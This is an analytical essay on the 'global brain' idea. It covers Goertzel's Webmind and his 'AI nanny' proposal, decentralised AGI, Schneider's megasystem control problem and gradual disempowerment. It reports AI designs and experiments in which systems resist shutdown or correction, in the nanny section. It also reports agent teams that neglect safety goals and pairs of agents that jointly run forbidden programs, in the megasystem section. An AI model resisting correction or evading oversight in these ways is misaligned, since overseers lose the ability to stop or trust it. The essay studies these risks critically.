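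The biologist Gregory Stock rejected this view of people. He thought selfishness and short-sightedness were natural and that modern society had succeeded despite them. Turchin largely agreed with Russell and hoped for a calamity terrible enough to force a change but mild enough to survive, with a new philosophy ready for the survivors. Mayer-Kress objected to the comparison itself, because cancer cells have escaped the body's coordination, while a global brain is coordinated by definition. He thought its members would support it once they saw that they benefited, much as people pay taxes, provided communication was good enough to detect and suppress rule-breaking. Brazil, for example, would find itself better off keeping its rainforest.

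Mayer-Kress gives a good reason to think that a global brain would not be a cancer, but a coordinated whole can still treat its parts badly, just as a healthy body kills some of its own cells every day. Paulo Garrido, who wrote on a related mailing list, argued that society is a tool for enlarging the freedom of individuals, and that if it became an organism that restricted them, people should kill it. Goertzel called this somewhat paranoid but natural. He replied that every major technology brings losses as well as gains, that people never give one up permanently, and that the global brain would prove irresistible. His prediction that people will accept the global brain doesn't answer Garrido's argument that they should kill it if it restricts them.

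Goertzel explained sanity in terms of how well the parts of a mind fit together. He suggested that the parts of the personality do not fit together in many people who count as insane, so a global brain would be sane if its parts understood one another. Sanity then becomes an engineering problem, and people and AI programs could repair faults while the system ran. However, mutual understanding does not ensure good goals, since an army whose units understand one another perfectly can still fight for a terrible cause. Goertzel himself worried that the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest.

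### The company that tried to build it

Goertzel soon had a commercial interest in the idea. In 1997 he and his partners set up the New York firm that became Webmind Inc. Goertzel (2001) recalls in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* that its software was meant to read everything on the Internet, understand much of it and post new information. He hoped this would jolt the network into becoming a new form of intelligence that no single person could create directly. On the business side, Goertzel, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Digital Intuition* that whichever company owned the Internet's intelligence would own the largest share of the Internet economy. Under this plan, Webmind would own the part of the global brain that did the thinking, even though the brain as a whole would emerge from everybody's activity.

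By early 2001 a team of about 45 had a working version with millions of nodes and billions of links. Its hundreds of interacting settings made it very hard to tune, and it was too slow for most products. Meanwhile, the company had found that simpler programs could sort texts and predict financial markets from the news without the full engine. Goertzel and colleagues still expected a program capable of intelligent conversation within one to three years, but investors had become cautious after the Internet bubble burst, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

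The failure is weak evidence against the idea, because the money ran out before anyone could test it at the intended scale. Large language models now do much of what Goertzel wanted from the software. They learn from a large part of the web, converse about it and add a lot of text to it. But their developers used a different method, and the web has not obviously become one mind as a result.

### What a centre adds

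In an interview with Heylighen for H+ Magazine, Goertzel recalled proposing at a 2001 workshop that an advanced AI should serve as the global brain's "global workspace". The idea draws on a theory of attention, which holds that specialised parts of the brain mostly work in parallel, but that a difficult problem may need all of them. The brain therefore broadcasts the problem to every part through the workspace, which has room for only one problem at a time. This would explain why people think consciously about one thing after another.

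*General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013), a short statement on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives a later version of the proposal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across many fields as people do. In this version, an AGI, or a community of them, would study what people write and do on the Internet and act as the "central conscious theater" of the global brain. The network's thinking would become more unified and explicitly goal-directed, and the AGI would become more intelligent by interacting with the network's people and software.

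A disease outbreak shows how this could work. A doctor in a port reports three strange fevers, a laboratory in another country finds an unfamiliar virus, and an airline notices that many passengers are ill. In Heylighen's network, each passes the problem to whoever seems able to help, and it may take weeks before anyone connects the three reports. An AI at the centre reads all three, along with thousands on other subjects, and selects the fever as the most urgent problem. It broadcasts one description to everyone who might know something. Hospitals search their records, laboratories compare samples, and shipping firms look up which crews were in port. The AI combines their answers and broadcasts the next question, such as where the virus first appeared. It keeps the goal of ending the outbreak after the public has lost interest, checking the number of cases every week and raising the alarm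 again if it increases.

The AI would change the network most by holding the goal over time. In a 2015 essay for IEET, Goertzel wrote that the global brain lacks the "extremely pushy" goal system that people get from the older parts of their brains. It keeps producing new patterns without a particular aim. An AI that returned to the same goal after every setback would enable the network to pass the test of recovery. It would also give the network a procedure for choosing what to pursue, which a market lacks.

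Heylighen saw no particular reason to copy the brain's bottleneck, because billions of people and their computers can work on many difficult problems in parallel instead of taking turns. Goertzel answered that some problems may be far harder than any a single person could attack, and might need the whole network. Heylighen agreed that this deserved investigation. He also accepted that everyone should hear about a pandemic at once, while news of a revolution in the Middle East might reach politicians everywhere but need not reach farmers in Latin America. But health agencies and news services can raise an alarm without a central mind. The case for a centre is stronger where thousands of contributions must fit into one plan, but neither Goertzel nor Heylighen named a problem that clearly requires this.

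### What a centre costs

An AI that selects problems needs a way to rank them, and any ranking reflects a goal. Suppose it gives one point for each life at risk and one for every $10 million. An outbreak that threatens 300 lives and $1 billion scores 400. A fault in banking software that threatens 10 lives and $5 billion scores 510, so the AI directs the world's attention to the banks. If each life counts for two points instead, the outbreak ranks first, with 700 points to 520. Someone could therefore shift the AI's priorities by changing one number, whereas shifting priorities in Heylighen's network would require altering a great many links.

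Mistakes would spread just as easily. If the AI mistook false positives from a batch of faulty test kits for an epidemic, it would set every laboratory to work on an outbreak that didn't exist, delaying work on real problems.

A central AI has one advantage for control, because identifiable people can redirect it or switch it off. But an owner, a government or a thief could do the same. Grok, an AI that answers users in public on X, already has a prominent position and a single owner, though only on one platform. Outsiders might not notice that someone had redirected a central AI. Heylighen complained in the interview that companies such as Google and Amazon keep their ranking methods secret, which makes it hard to detect whether they favour businesses that pay them. He considered commercial secrecy a major obstacle to a true global brain.

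The two men also disagreed about freedom. Heylighen said that people would have as much of it as they wanted, since the global brain would offer a quick recommendation to those in a hurry and a long list of options to everyone else. He added that culture already shapes most beliefs without anyone noticing, whereas a computer's reasons could at least be inspected. Goertzel was less sure, because he thought people might feel just as free while a well-organised mind influenced them far more coherently than their present surroundings do. Such a system might offer freedom to anyone who wanted it while encouraging habits of mind that left few people wanting it. A central AI makes this more likely, because it can pursue one aim through millions of separate suggestions.

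Goertzel doesn't expect people to remain essential. He told Heylighen that AGIs would come to dominate the global brain as they grew more intelligent than people, and that some would eventually leave the human world behind. Heylighen replied that an AGI would solve few real problems without the vast knowledge that people had put online. Needing that knowledge is a good reason for an AGI to stay connected to the global brain while it learns, but a weaker one once it can gather its own data.

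### The AI nanny

Goertzel's most ambitious central AI would have power over machines as well as attention. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) fears a badly managed Singularity, when technology advances so fast that people can no longer predict or steer the result. He argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever greater damage, and that people will be less and less able to keep watch. He also argues that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable and that no one knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI that is reliably friendly. He therefore suggests a more limited AI, perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, to keep order while people work on that problem.

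Goertzel's AI nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots. Its preset goals would include ending disease and scarcity, and it would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It should avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, and stay open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its instructions. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, his 2012 journal paper, also considers a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

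Goertzel calls the idea odious, compares it to government, and says he wants people to think about it and look for alternatives. He admits that the nanny might misread its goals, including the instruction to listen when people tell it that it has misread them, and he would want experience with it before giving it much power. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that someone might discover a fatal flaw after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

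The design makes that outcome more likely than Goertzel acknowledges. One of the nanny's preset goals is to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out the others, and that includes a reliable way to shut it down. The rule about majorities gives little protection, because the nanny itself judges what people would oppose if they knew. Goertzel may be right to see no reason why an AI with fixed goals would become a greedy dictator, but it would still be dangerous if those goals were slightly wrong, and this one would be built to resist correction by anything except persuasion.

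Critics also doubt that the nanny would be easier to build than a friendly superintelligence. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's argument that making the nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel finds it implausible that the nanny could be the harder task, since it need not keep its goals intact while redesigning itself. That removes one hard problem, but someone still has to define what people value precisely enough to guide a machine that controls the world's robots, and nobody has shown how to do that.

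Goertzel says that either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate closely to build the nanny, or one party would have to install it without asking the rest. Developers might secretly program it to obey only them. He replies that they would hesitate, because rivals who suspected this might capture and torture them for the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk. The first reply describes a fight for control of the world more than a safeguard against one, so his answer depends mostly on the project being open, international and democratic.

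### Keeping the centre out of one owner's hands

Goertzel told Cointelegraph that he had believed for three decades that AI should be decentralized (*In '93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized*). This is now the main theme of his public work. He runs SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services without a central operator. In an interview with the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Безработица и голод* (2026), he described the current AI industry as an oligopoly of data and computing power. He expects the breakthrough to come from pooling specialists and servers around the world. In his book *The Consciousness Explosion*, he writes that the global brain, rather than any individual AGI, will become superintelligent, and warns that large technology companies and selected governments are trying to create a Singularity they control.

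He distrusts the companies' promises of restraint too. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on leading laboratories in September 2026 to slow the improvement of their models, Goertzel (2026) attacked the proposal in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. He also called the thesis that superintelligent AI would kill everyone "extremely incorrect". In 2011 he had been willing to consider a delay of 200 years, with an AI to enforce it.

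UX Magazine's *Decentralized AI Is the Future* describes two parts of Goertzel's technical plan. Hyperon, a successor to his OpenCog project, combines several kinds of AI. ASI Chain, still in development, is a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together so that no single operator can rewrite it. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI*, an announcement of one of his talks, adds computing centres that communities would own. Together, these parts are supposed to stop any one corporation or state from taking control of AGI.

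Spreading an AI over many owners' machines would make it harder to seize, but it would not settle who sets its goals. Heylighen remarked in the *H+ Magazine* interview that where Google runs its computers hardly matters compared with how it sifts the data. A central theatre that ran on 10,000 computers in 100 countries could still choose one problem at a time using a single ranking, and somebody would have to decide how many points a life is worth. Goertzel's projects use digital tokens to coordinate the participants. If votes are proportional to tokens, anyone who buys 60% of them can set the ranking alone and effectively own the network.

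Decentralisation also makes a system harder to stop, and Goertzel seems to accept this. MPost's *Decentralized Intelligence* (2026) reports that he doubts humanity can keep lasting control of superintelligent AI, and thinks it more realistic to deploy such AI in systems where many different people take part and give feedback. People would then influence the AI without being able to switch it off. Their influence would matter only if the AI kept responding to it, and Goertzel's timetable leaves little time to find out whether it would. He told Cointelegraph that AGI was likely within one to three years, and in *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, a recorded debate, the two men discussed a jump from AGI to superintelligence within months.

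According to MPost, Goertzel conceded that people will not choose decentralised AI for its principles if centralised AI works better. His network therefore has to compete on quality with the companies that, by his own account, hold most of the data and computing power.

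## Schneider's Global Brain Argument and the control of combined AI services

Goertzel wanted to build a global brain, but the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) warns in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that technology companies may build one by accident, because linking their services ever more closely is profitable. She finds older writing on the subject, including Heylighen's and Goertzel's, too utopian. Her paper grew out of lectures she gave in Lisbon in June 2024. She finished it in January 2025 and the journal put it online a year later, so she wrote it before the 2026 experiments that bear on its main claim.

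### The argument

The Global Brain Argument has four premises:

1. AI keeps improving until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain, with an integrated presence across the worldwide Internet that includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
3. People become dynamic nodes, or d-nodes, of a global brain by connecting to it.
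4. If the first three premises hold, the people who have connected are part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that these people are, or will be, part of a global brain.

Hyperintelligence covers both superintelligences, which would outdo people at everything, and savant systems, which handle many kinds of task but are far better than people at some and far worse at others. Schneider's examples of savants are chatbots of the GPT-4 generation, which could write a ten-page paper in seconds but also invented facts and flattered their users. Because savants count as hyperintelligent, she holds that the first premise is already true. She also rejects the common view that AI must match an ordinary person at everything before it can become superintelligent. A savant would have to lose some of its abilities to match an ordinary person, so the human-like AI that some people expect as a warning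 sign may never arrive.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree and go further. They argue that any single scale of intelligence depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. Suppose an AI scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in handling objects, and a person scores 50 and 80. With equal weights, the person averages 65 and the AI 60, but if mathematics counts double, the AI averages 70 and the person 60. They prefer the term "strange intelligence" to "savant", partly because many autistic people object to the savant stereotype. They strengthen the first premise but don't address whether such systems would form a global brain.

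A d-node both sends information to the system and changes in response to what comes back. A camera that films a beach only sends, so it is a node but not a d-node. A woman scrolling through social media is a d-node, because each pause shows the platform what holds her attention. The platform then changes what she sees, which affects what she thinks about and clicks on next. Brain implants could tighten this loop, but Schneider thinks a phone is enough, so she accepts the third premise too. Her doubts are about the second, which she expects to come true between 2030 and 2035 if it hasn't already.

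### Five conditions, applied to Google

Schneider gives a working definition of a global brain with five conditions:

1. It is a complex adaptive system.
2. It draws on a significant amount of Internet content.
3. It has many of the human brain's capacities, such as attention, memory, prediction and face recognition.
4. It includes nodes, such as data centres, sensors and human users.
5. Either it makes decisions and pursues goals of its own, or an organisation controls it.

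Schneider calls the system "leashed in" if an organisation controls it and it has no goals of its own, and autonomous if it does have its own goals. The two can overlap, since an organisation may control a system most of the time while parts of it act independently. To count as autonomous, a system must be able to act without constant supervision and get round people's attempts to override it. It need not have beliefs or desires, which makes Schneider's definition of autonomy less demanding than List's definition of an agent.

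Her main example is Alphabet, Google's parent company. Suppose a man searches for flights to Lisbon and books one. The confirmation arrives in his Gmail, where Google's assistant reads it, adds the trip to his calendar and suggests three hotels. He picks one, and his choice affects which hotels the search engine shows the next traveller. The table applies the definition to these linked services.

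| Condition | Google's search, mail and assistant |
|---|---|
| Complex adaptive system | Largely met: websites adapt to the search ranking, Google adjusts the ranking, and users respond to both |
| Internet content | Met: the search engine covers much of the public web |
| Brain-like capacities | Met: the assistant can interpret text and images, remember and predict |
| Nodes | Met: the network includes data centres, phones and users |
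| Own goals or a controlling organisation | Met, because Alphabet controls the services |

On this reading, a leashed-in global brain already exists. But Schneider finds it hard to tell whether one does, apparently because the second premise also requires integration. She lists several signs of integration: the services do different jobs, work together smoothly, share models and databases, adjust to one another in real time and follow central goals. All of these come in degrees, and she doesn't say how much integration is enough, so two people could agree on every fact about Google in 2035 and still disagree about whether her forecast had come true.

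Central goals also make Google less like a complex adaptive system, which isn't fully directed from the centre. But Schneider allows for hubs within a decentralised network, and much of the adaptation in Google's network comes from people and websites that Alphabet doesn't direct. The case for calling Google a global brain would therefore be weaker without its users.

Those users may have little choice about taking part. A woman whose office edits its documents in Google Docs has to use it to do her job. Schneider connects this with "dissolvence", the loss of freedom that parts undergo when they form a larger whole. Cells in an animal can do less on their own than free-living cells, but the animal can do much that no cell could. Whether people would gain from giving up freedom in a similar way depends on what the larger system does for them.

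### The megasystem control problem

A megasystem consists of many AI services linked closely enough to behave as one system. A proprietary megasystem would combine one company's services, such as Alphabet's, while a hybrid one would combine services from several organisations. The megasystem control problem is that each developer tries to align its own product (make it behave as people want), but nobody is responsible for what the products do together. Schneider compares testing the products separately to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves.

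Suppose a news assistant reports a possible shortage of an antibiotic. A program that orders stock for pharmacies reads the report and doubles its order. The wholesaler's program detects the surge in demand and warns customers of delays, the news assistant reports the warning, and worried patients ask their doctors for an extra packet. Within a week there is a real shortage. Each program did what its developer intended and would pass an inspection on its own. Each company can explain its own program, but none of them sees the whole loop. If one company withdraws its program, the remaining programs can keep the panic going.

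Schneider herself offers only weak evidence that combined services will do worse things than this. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI teams playing hide-and-seek learned to hoard objects, but the designers had set the aims of the game. She also cites Sydney, an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023, but Sydney is a poor example because it was a single chatbot talking to people. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) separates surprises that arise between one agent and its environment, as Sydney's did, from those that arise when agents interact.

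Experiments with groups provide better evidence. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

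No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within a budget of $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient across all 100. The budget would pay for only 14 treatments, enough for half the people with sepsis, so the agents had to decide how many lives to give up to save money.

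The study compared programs written by a single agent with programs written by a team of one manager and eight programmers who each wrote one part. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

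Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The programmers kept to their own parts, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on patient data and see which patients it missed. Across all the models, single agents scored an estimated 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fits the news task less well.

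Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification for the whole system, together with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. These results support Schneider's concern. They also show that a hybrid megasystem is a hard case, because although one operator can appoint a safety lead with access to every file, nobody can give one access to the internal systems of Alphabet, Microsoft and their Chinese competitors.

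The support is limited because the teams contained no people, used only Anthropic's models, and neglected a goal in their instructions rather than developing a new one. The individual agents may also be partly at fault. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several studies of this kind and points out that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

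*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) avoids that difficulty by proving mathematically that two agents can each be safe on every possible input and still be unsafe together. Suppose one agent writes programs but never runs them, and another runs only programs that a fellow agent sends it. Neither can run a forbidden program alone, but together they can. The proof does not show that such pairs are common.

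*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing the order in which agents took turns dramatically changed the outcomes, even though the agents had identical ethical instructions. This happened partly because later agents treated the reasoning of earlier ones as evidence. Eight agents can take turns in 40,320 orders, so an inspector could not test every order even for a small group.

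*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses a phase diagram to predict when conformity will make a population of agents misaligned. Physicists use such diagrams to show the temperatures and pressures at which water freezes. If the method worked for commercial services, a regulator could watch for dangerous conditions without following every exchange between agents.

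Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, reports that OpenAI's agents formed a group with shared aims in July 2026. This makes an autonomous megasystem more plausible, because the company had not planned for the agents to work together. But the members were all AI agents from one developer, so the case is weak evidence about whether people would come to serve such a group's aims or whether rival companies' services would join it.

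### Who could oversee a megasystem

Schneider told Eric Markowitz of Big Think that people are far more likely to lose control of a megasystem than of a single rogue AI. She called for research that traces how models influence one another across a network, for critics who don't work for AI companies, and for international talks. The first two would help people understand a megasystem, but nobody could redirect or stop one without some authority over the links between services. In the antibiotic example, a regulator might order the pharmacies' program to ignore the news assistant for a week. Stock exchanges do something similar when they halt trading during a crash, regardless of whose programs caused it.

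Rules also have to protect careful companies from careless competitors. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine the crews of 100 fishing boats hearing a warning about whales. Ninety crews turn back, but ten sail on and return with a full catch, so fewer heed the warning next time. AI agents that behave well may lose out to others in the same way, so Bariach and Law want as much investment in the agents' shared rules and incentives as in the agents themselves. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found only six papers that connect AI safety and AI ethics on the point that safe individual systems may not make a safe collective.

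### The network identification problem

A regulator who wants to stop a network must first know what belongs to it. Schneider argues that neither users nor specialists will be able to tell where a megasystem begins and ends, because networks overlap and some of their parts may be secret. She calls this the network identification problem.

A running app, for example, might send a woman's route to a mapping company, to an advertiser that guesses her income from her neighbourhood, and through a data broker to an intelligence agency, though she knows only about the mapping company. If the advertisements affect where she shops, she is a d-node in the advertiser's network too, while the agency may only watch her. The abstract of Schneider's lectures, in LanCog's *Petrus Hispanus Lectures 2024*, allows for one dominant global brain, two enemy brains or several competing ones, so the runner could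 belong to more than one without knowing how many.

This makes it hard for her to judge the network's answers, since she can't identify their source. It also weakens oversight. An official who inspects Google's assistant may be looking at one node of a larger network, and each company can truthfully report that its own part is safe. An order to shut down the assistant may leave the rest of the network running.

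But a regulator may not need a complete map. Health officials trace an infected person's contacts without mapping every contact in the city. An investigator could likewise start with the unusual antibiotic orders, follow them back to the wholesaler's warning and then find the news report. This would require companies to keep records of which services exchange data and to show those records to the investigator. The investigation would still fail wherever the trail led to a secret system.

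### True by definition?

Schneider's conclusion follows from her premises, but largely because of what "node" means. A d-node of a global brain is one of its parts, so once the third premise states that people are d-nodes, the remaining steps add almost nothing. The third premise also depends on the second, since nobody can be a node of a global brain that doesn't exist. Yet Schneider accepts the third and is unsure of the second. She presumably means that people already have two-way links with services that may become a global brain, or may secretly be one. That claim is easy to accept, so whether the argument succeeds depends entirely on the second premise.

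Her best answer is that a definition can still draw attention to something important. Everyone who buys and sells is part of an economy by definition, but it matters a great deal to a factory worker that a bank on another continent can put him out of work. Being part of a global brain would likewise mean events elsewhere in the network affect a person in ways she can't see.

Schneider doesn't claim a closer union than this. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that when a man with Alzheimer's disease relies on a notebook to remember, the notebook can be part of his mind. Schneider doubts that using a laptop extends the mind in this way, though she thinks a well-integrated brain implant might. She also doesn't claim that a global brain would be conscious. The word "brain" therefore suggests more than her argument requires, and "economy" might be a better comparison.

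### What the "or" lets in

Any large corporate network that meets the other four conditions also meets the fifth. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft therefore have strong claims to qualify, as does Google. Oddly, the fifth condition excludes Heylighen's network, which has neither a controller nor goals of its own.

Schneider can reply that leashed-in and autonomous systems belong under one definition because the first can turn into the second. A company might give its services more freedom to act, link them to services it doesn't own and gradually lose control of them. Regulators who watched only for autonomous systems would notice the change too late. This is a good reason to monitor both, but not to make one forecast for both. The forecast would be correct even if Alphabet ran a fully integrated network in 2035 and still had full control of it. Schneider says a global brain may become autonomous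 over time, but gives no separate date for this.

### Can anything refute it?

Schneider suspects that governments may be building "shadow megasystems" that secretly combine data from public platforms with their own sensors and supercomputers. She therefore declines to say whether a global brain exists today. The suspicion is reasonable, but it makes her forecast hard to refute. If nobody has found a global brain by 2035, a defender can say that it is secret or that its boundaries are too hard to identify.

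Schneider acknowledges this and says it may frustrate readers. She can fairly argue that our ignorance about secret systems is a reason to investigate them. But a forecast also needs some possible result that would count against it. She could supply one by limiting the forecast to public services and naming a test for whether they have goals of their own.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a mathematical version of the prediction test. In this version, treating a group as one rational agent must also predict how the group responds when someone changes its circumstances. Calling a stone rational because it is indifferent to every outcome would be useless here, since it wouldn't help predict what the stone will do.

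They tried the test on a simulation of five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much to pollute. If a country acts as one agent, it chooses its pollution q to maximise

U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

where Q is the total pollution of all five countries, and A, B and D describe the country's benefits and costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

so the country should pollute less when the others pollute more. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and compared the model's predictions with the results of the votes. When each country adopted its median vote, the model's error was 89% smaller than that of a forecast that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the model did 9% worse than that forecast. How well a country can pass for a single agent thus depends on its voting rule as well as on its citizens.

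Jørgensen and colleagues also show that a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has. In a common type of learning program, one component chooses actions that a second component rates highly, and the second tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither component aims to maximise the reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two together act as an agent that does. The result shows that an autonomous global brain is a coherent idea, but not that goals will arise by accident, because designers build these programs to maximise reward.

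A researcher could apply the test to Google by supposing that the whole network aims to keep people online. If a law then stopped search, mail and the assistant from sharing data, the researcher should be able to predict from that goal how the services would find other ways to hold users' attention. A correct prediction would still not show that the network was autonomous, because Alphabet may want the same thing. A better experiment would be for Alphabet to sincerely try to reduce the time people spend online. If its services and users kept finding new ways back to the old level, Alphabet would appear to have much less control over the network.

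### How much of the danger needs autonomy

Most of the harms Schneider describes don't require an autonomous system. A government could use a leashed-in global brain to watch its population, and a company could use one to keep people hooked. She particularly worries about chatbots that act as companions, learn a user's weaknesses and use the persuasive methods of social media. People may get used to each small step and notice too late how much of their judgement they have given up. She told Markowitz that chatbots could also lead millions of people towards the same ideas while each person felt original. In *The real long-term dangers of AI*, Bailey and Schneider are also mainly concerned with the freedom to think, and they advise against arguing over killer robots.

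Autonomy matters for a narrower set of dangers, such as a system that gathers resources for itself, attacks other networks or resists people who try to stop it. Schneider argues that such behaviour could emerge from services whose developers never intended it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who share her view of intelligence, say that AI's makers impose its goals. If they are right about individual systems, Schneider would need evidence that combining systems produces different goals. The sepsis experiment shows only that a combined system can fail to pursue the goals it already has.

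The case for acting on the other dangers is stronger, and doesn't depend on whether a global brain exists. Privacy laws, independent audits and a real choice between providers would help against a company that manipulates its users. Tighter control of the AI wouldn't help, because it would give more power to whoever controls it. People could also lose influence even without an autonomous AI or a malicious owner, if the institutions that now depend on them came to need them less.

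## Gradual disempowerment: how a mixed system could stop serving people

An economy, a culture or a state serves people partly because it cannot run without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could end this dependence, and that people could then lose their influence over all three even if no AI sought power and nobody planned it. Companies, officials and ordinary users would each let AI do a task because it did the task better or more cheaply, and together these decisions would reduce people's influence.

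People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, complain or choose what to buy. They also influence them because the systems need their work. A government that wants to fire on a crowd has to find soldiers who will shoot, and a firm that wants to cheat its customers has to find staff who will keep quiet. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this second influence because no society has ever been without it. If AI replaces the soldiers and the staff, this check disappears even if the laws stay the same. AI could also strengthen existing bad incentives. A company that profits from compulsive gambling, for instance, could use it to keep gamblers playing longer.

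People can hand over a task without losing power. Passengers let a pilot fly the plane, but they can choose another airline, and governments can ground the fleet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases where people have lost their influence and no longer have a realistic way to regain it.

### Economies and states

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hypothetical hammer factory owner who knows the workers' families and wants to keep everyone on. A competitor installs robots, customers buy the cheapest hammers, and the owner has to do the same or close. If this happens in most industries, people lose their wages and much of their influence over what the economy produces, because firms make what someone will pay for. Factories could then run at full capacity, supplying machines to other firms, while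 households got less.

Jan Kulveit told CBS News that states need citizens to pay taxes and fight. He compared a state that runs on AI to an oil state, whose rulers depend less on their people's taxes and tend to be authoritarian. Norway is an exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. His co-author David Duvenaud argued in a podcast interview that democracy grew out of competition, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them power built better armies and economies. Many people also won the vote through strikes and uprisings, which his account leaves out. But people without jobs can't strike, and both strikes and uprisings worked partly because rulers and employers needed the people who took part.

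### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. People pass on songs, beliefs and habits with small changes, and some versions spread further than others. Until now, every version has needed people to create it, choose it and live by it, which has limited how harmful it could become. A sect that forbade its members to work would soon run out of food. If machines did the farming, the sect could last for generations and keep recruiting.

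*Memetic Capture* (2026) describes how AI could take over people's part in this process, starting with production. A songwriter who spends a month on a song competes with a program that makes a thousand overnight, each fitted to one listener's taste. She can keep writing, but fewer people will hear her songs and she may not earn a living from them. AI also increasingly selects which songs, articles and opinions reach an audience, and therefore which survive.

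*Memetic Capture* considers the loss of human conversation the most profound change. People work out what they believe by talking to others, and an AI companion, mentor or debating partner can take the other person's place. The paper concludes that this cuts the link between culture and human experience. That goes too far, since users still bring their own experience to the conversation. But they lose the experience of a friend, who might have objected because of something that happened to her.

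AI is also becoming an audience. When a man asks an assistant for the day's news, the assistant may read twenty articles while he reads none. A journalist who wants to reach him must write something the assistant will pick out. If most of her readers find her work through assistants, her sense of a good story will adjust to what assistants select.

It is uncertain what kind of culture would result. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) points out that language models learn present-day norms and biases, reproduce them around the world and so shape the text that later models learn from. This could keep culture as it is instead of making it strange, and the paper leaves open what will happen to diversity. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) predicts that people and AI will change culture together in ways that are hard to foresee or steer, but doesn't conclude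 that people have lost their agency.

Competition between groups may also be a natural counterweight. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) used a simulation to study the danger that efficient AI crowds out the slow experiments that produce new ideas. In the simulation, such competition could favour a lighter use of AI that preserved more human variety. However, this required strong boundaries between the groups, and a worldwide network tends to weaken them.

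### What happens to a ranking

A small example shows how people's taste could lose its effect on what circulates. A report on a town's water supply and a rumour about an actor compete for first place on a platform that ranks posts by total engagement. Together they receive 1,000 likes and replies. People prefer the report by 70 to 30. AI accounts prefer the rumour by 60 to 40, because their owners want followers and the rumour starts more conversations. None of these owners tries to manipulate the ranking, although some on real platforms do.

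| AI accounts' share of engagement | Report's lead among people | Rumour's lead among AI accounts | Report's total | Rumour's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360 | 20 | 670 | 330 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 550 | 450 |
| 90% | 40 | 180 | 430 | 570 |

People's preference stays the same, but the lead it gives the report falls from 360 to 40. The rumour moves ahead once AI accounts supply more than two-thirds of the engagement. At 90%, the rumour would stay first even if every person chose the report, because people's 100 likes and replies would be fewer than the rumour's lead of 180 among the AI accounts.

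The example assumes that the platform counts all engagement equally, that people's taste stays the same and that the AI accounts' taste differs from it. If the AI accounts supplied 90% of the engagement but split evenly, the report would still lead by 40. If they split 53 to 47 in favour of the rumour, the rumour would lead. Assuming that people's taste is fixed probably overstates their influence, since readers who see rumours at the top every day may come to like them. The platform could instead count only the engagement of verified people, and it has a good reason to do so as long as advertisers pay to reach customers.

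### How trouble spreads

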